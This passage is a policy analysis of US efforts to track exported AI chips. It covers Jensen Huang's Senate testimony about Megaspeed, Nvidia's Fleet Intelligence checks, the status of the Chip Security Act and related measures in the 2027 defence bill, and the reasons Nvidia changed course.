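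Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public with his earlier denials. "It was not a lie," he replied, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres. Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

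His answer is useful evidence on the choice in the bill. Nvidia inspected a reluctant customer and came away with an impression, but did not learn whether all the chips were there. It could still stop selling to that customer. A signed reply from each chip would have shown how many were responding from Singapore or Malaysia, regardless of who controlled physical access to them.

Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a new technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, a purpose that Nvidia had declined to discuss a year earlier. He also warned that some customers or countries might not accept it. This was a milder form of the old argument about foreign trust, which he now presented as a difficulty in carrying out the check rather than a reason to oppose it. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent computing power to others, Huang said that the renters were not his customers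 and that identifying them was a real problem.

He continued to favour selling some chips to China. When Senator Katie Britt asked him why, he said older generations of American technology should be able to compete there if the government allowed it.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act had by then become part of a larger package. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, outlines them:

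- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

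The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and a Senate committee approved another. In September, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

Scott's committee oversees export controls, and his was the last approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called it the first time he had signalled support. In 2002 the chairman of the committee responsible for copyright refused the same kind of approval, and the proposed mandate on computers failed.

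As of 5 December 2026, none of this is law. House and Senate leaders have agreed to put the three measures in the defence bill and expect to release the combined text within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. Sponsors like to attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign because he wants the military spending. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass as high as 65 per cent. He apparently did not know of Scott's decision, which came out the same day.

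If the tracking measure passes in its looser form, the Commerce Department will decide how strict it is. "Location tracking or inventory monitoring" could require a signed ping from every exported chip or only an inventory spreadsheet.

### Why Nvidia moved

Better technology explains little of the change. The signing key was in Nvidia's chips before the bill existed, and Fleet Intelligence was almost a year old when the company made it compulsory for some customers. Because the tools were ready, Nvidia could act within days of Huang's return, but they had been ready for months without Nvidia requiring anyone to use them.

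The threat of a law had some effect earlier. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary tool, seven months after the bill appeared, which was a natural response to a proposed mandate. Nvidia also took part in technical talks with Foster. But for most of this period the threat was not very credible, because the White House was relaxing its controls, Nvidia had just defeated the Gain AI Act, and in September 2026 the company was still trying to weaken the defence bill.

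The scandal best explains the timing, since Nvidia imposed the checks 18 days after Huang resigned and three days before he faced the Senate. The scandal influenced Nvidia largely by making the law more likely. It drew public attention to an obscure enforcement problem and made it politically risky for senators to be seen helping the company. The effects of the scandal and the bill are therefore hard to separate. Nvidia might have responded to the scandal only with new compliance staff if there had been no bill, and it could probably have kept resisting the bill if there had been no scandal.

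Fleet Intelligence costs Nvidia little to run. Chinese distrust of tracked chips would also cost the company less than before, because it no longer tells investors to expect revenue from China. Nvidia would lose far more by giving up the sales themselves. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, and Huang defended that trade in front of hostile senators. When Banks reminded him at the hearing of the campaign against the Gain AI Act and asked whether he now supported the bill, Huang said he did not recall the comment.

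Now that Nvidia has imposed a check on its own customers, it may come to prefer a law that binds every chipmaker, as the V-chip rule bound every television maker. An overseas cloud company that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can now buy from AMD instead, but a mandate would cover AMD's chips too. Nvidia still has the same reasons to oppose licences that could switch a chip off, and Foster's next bill will test that opposition.
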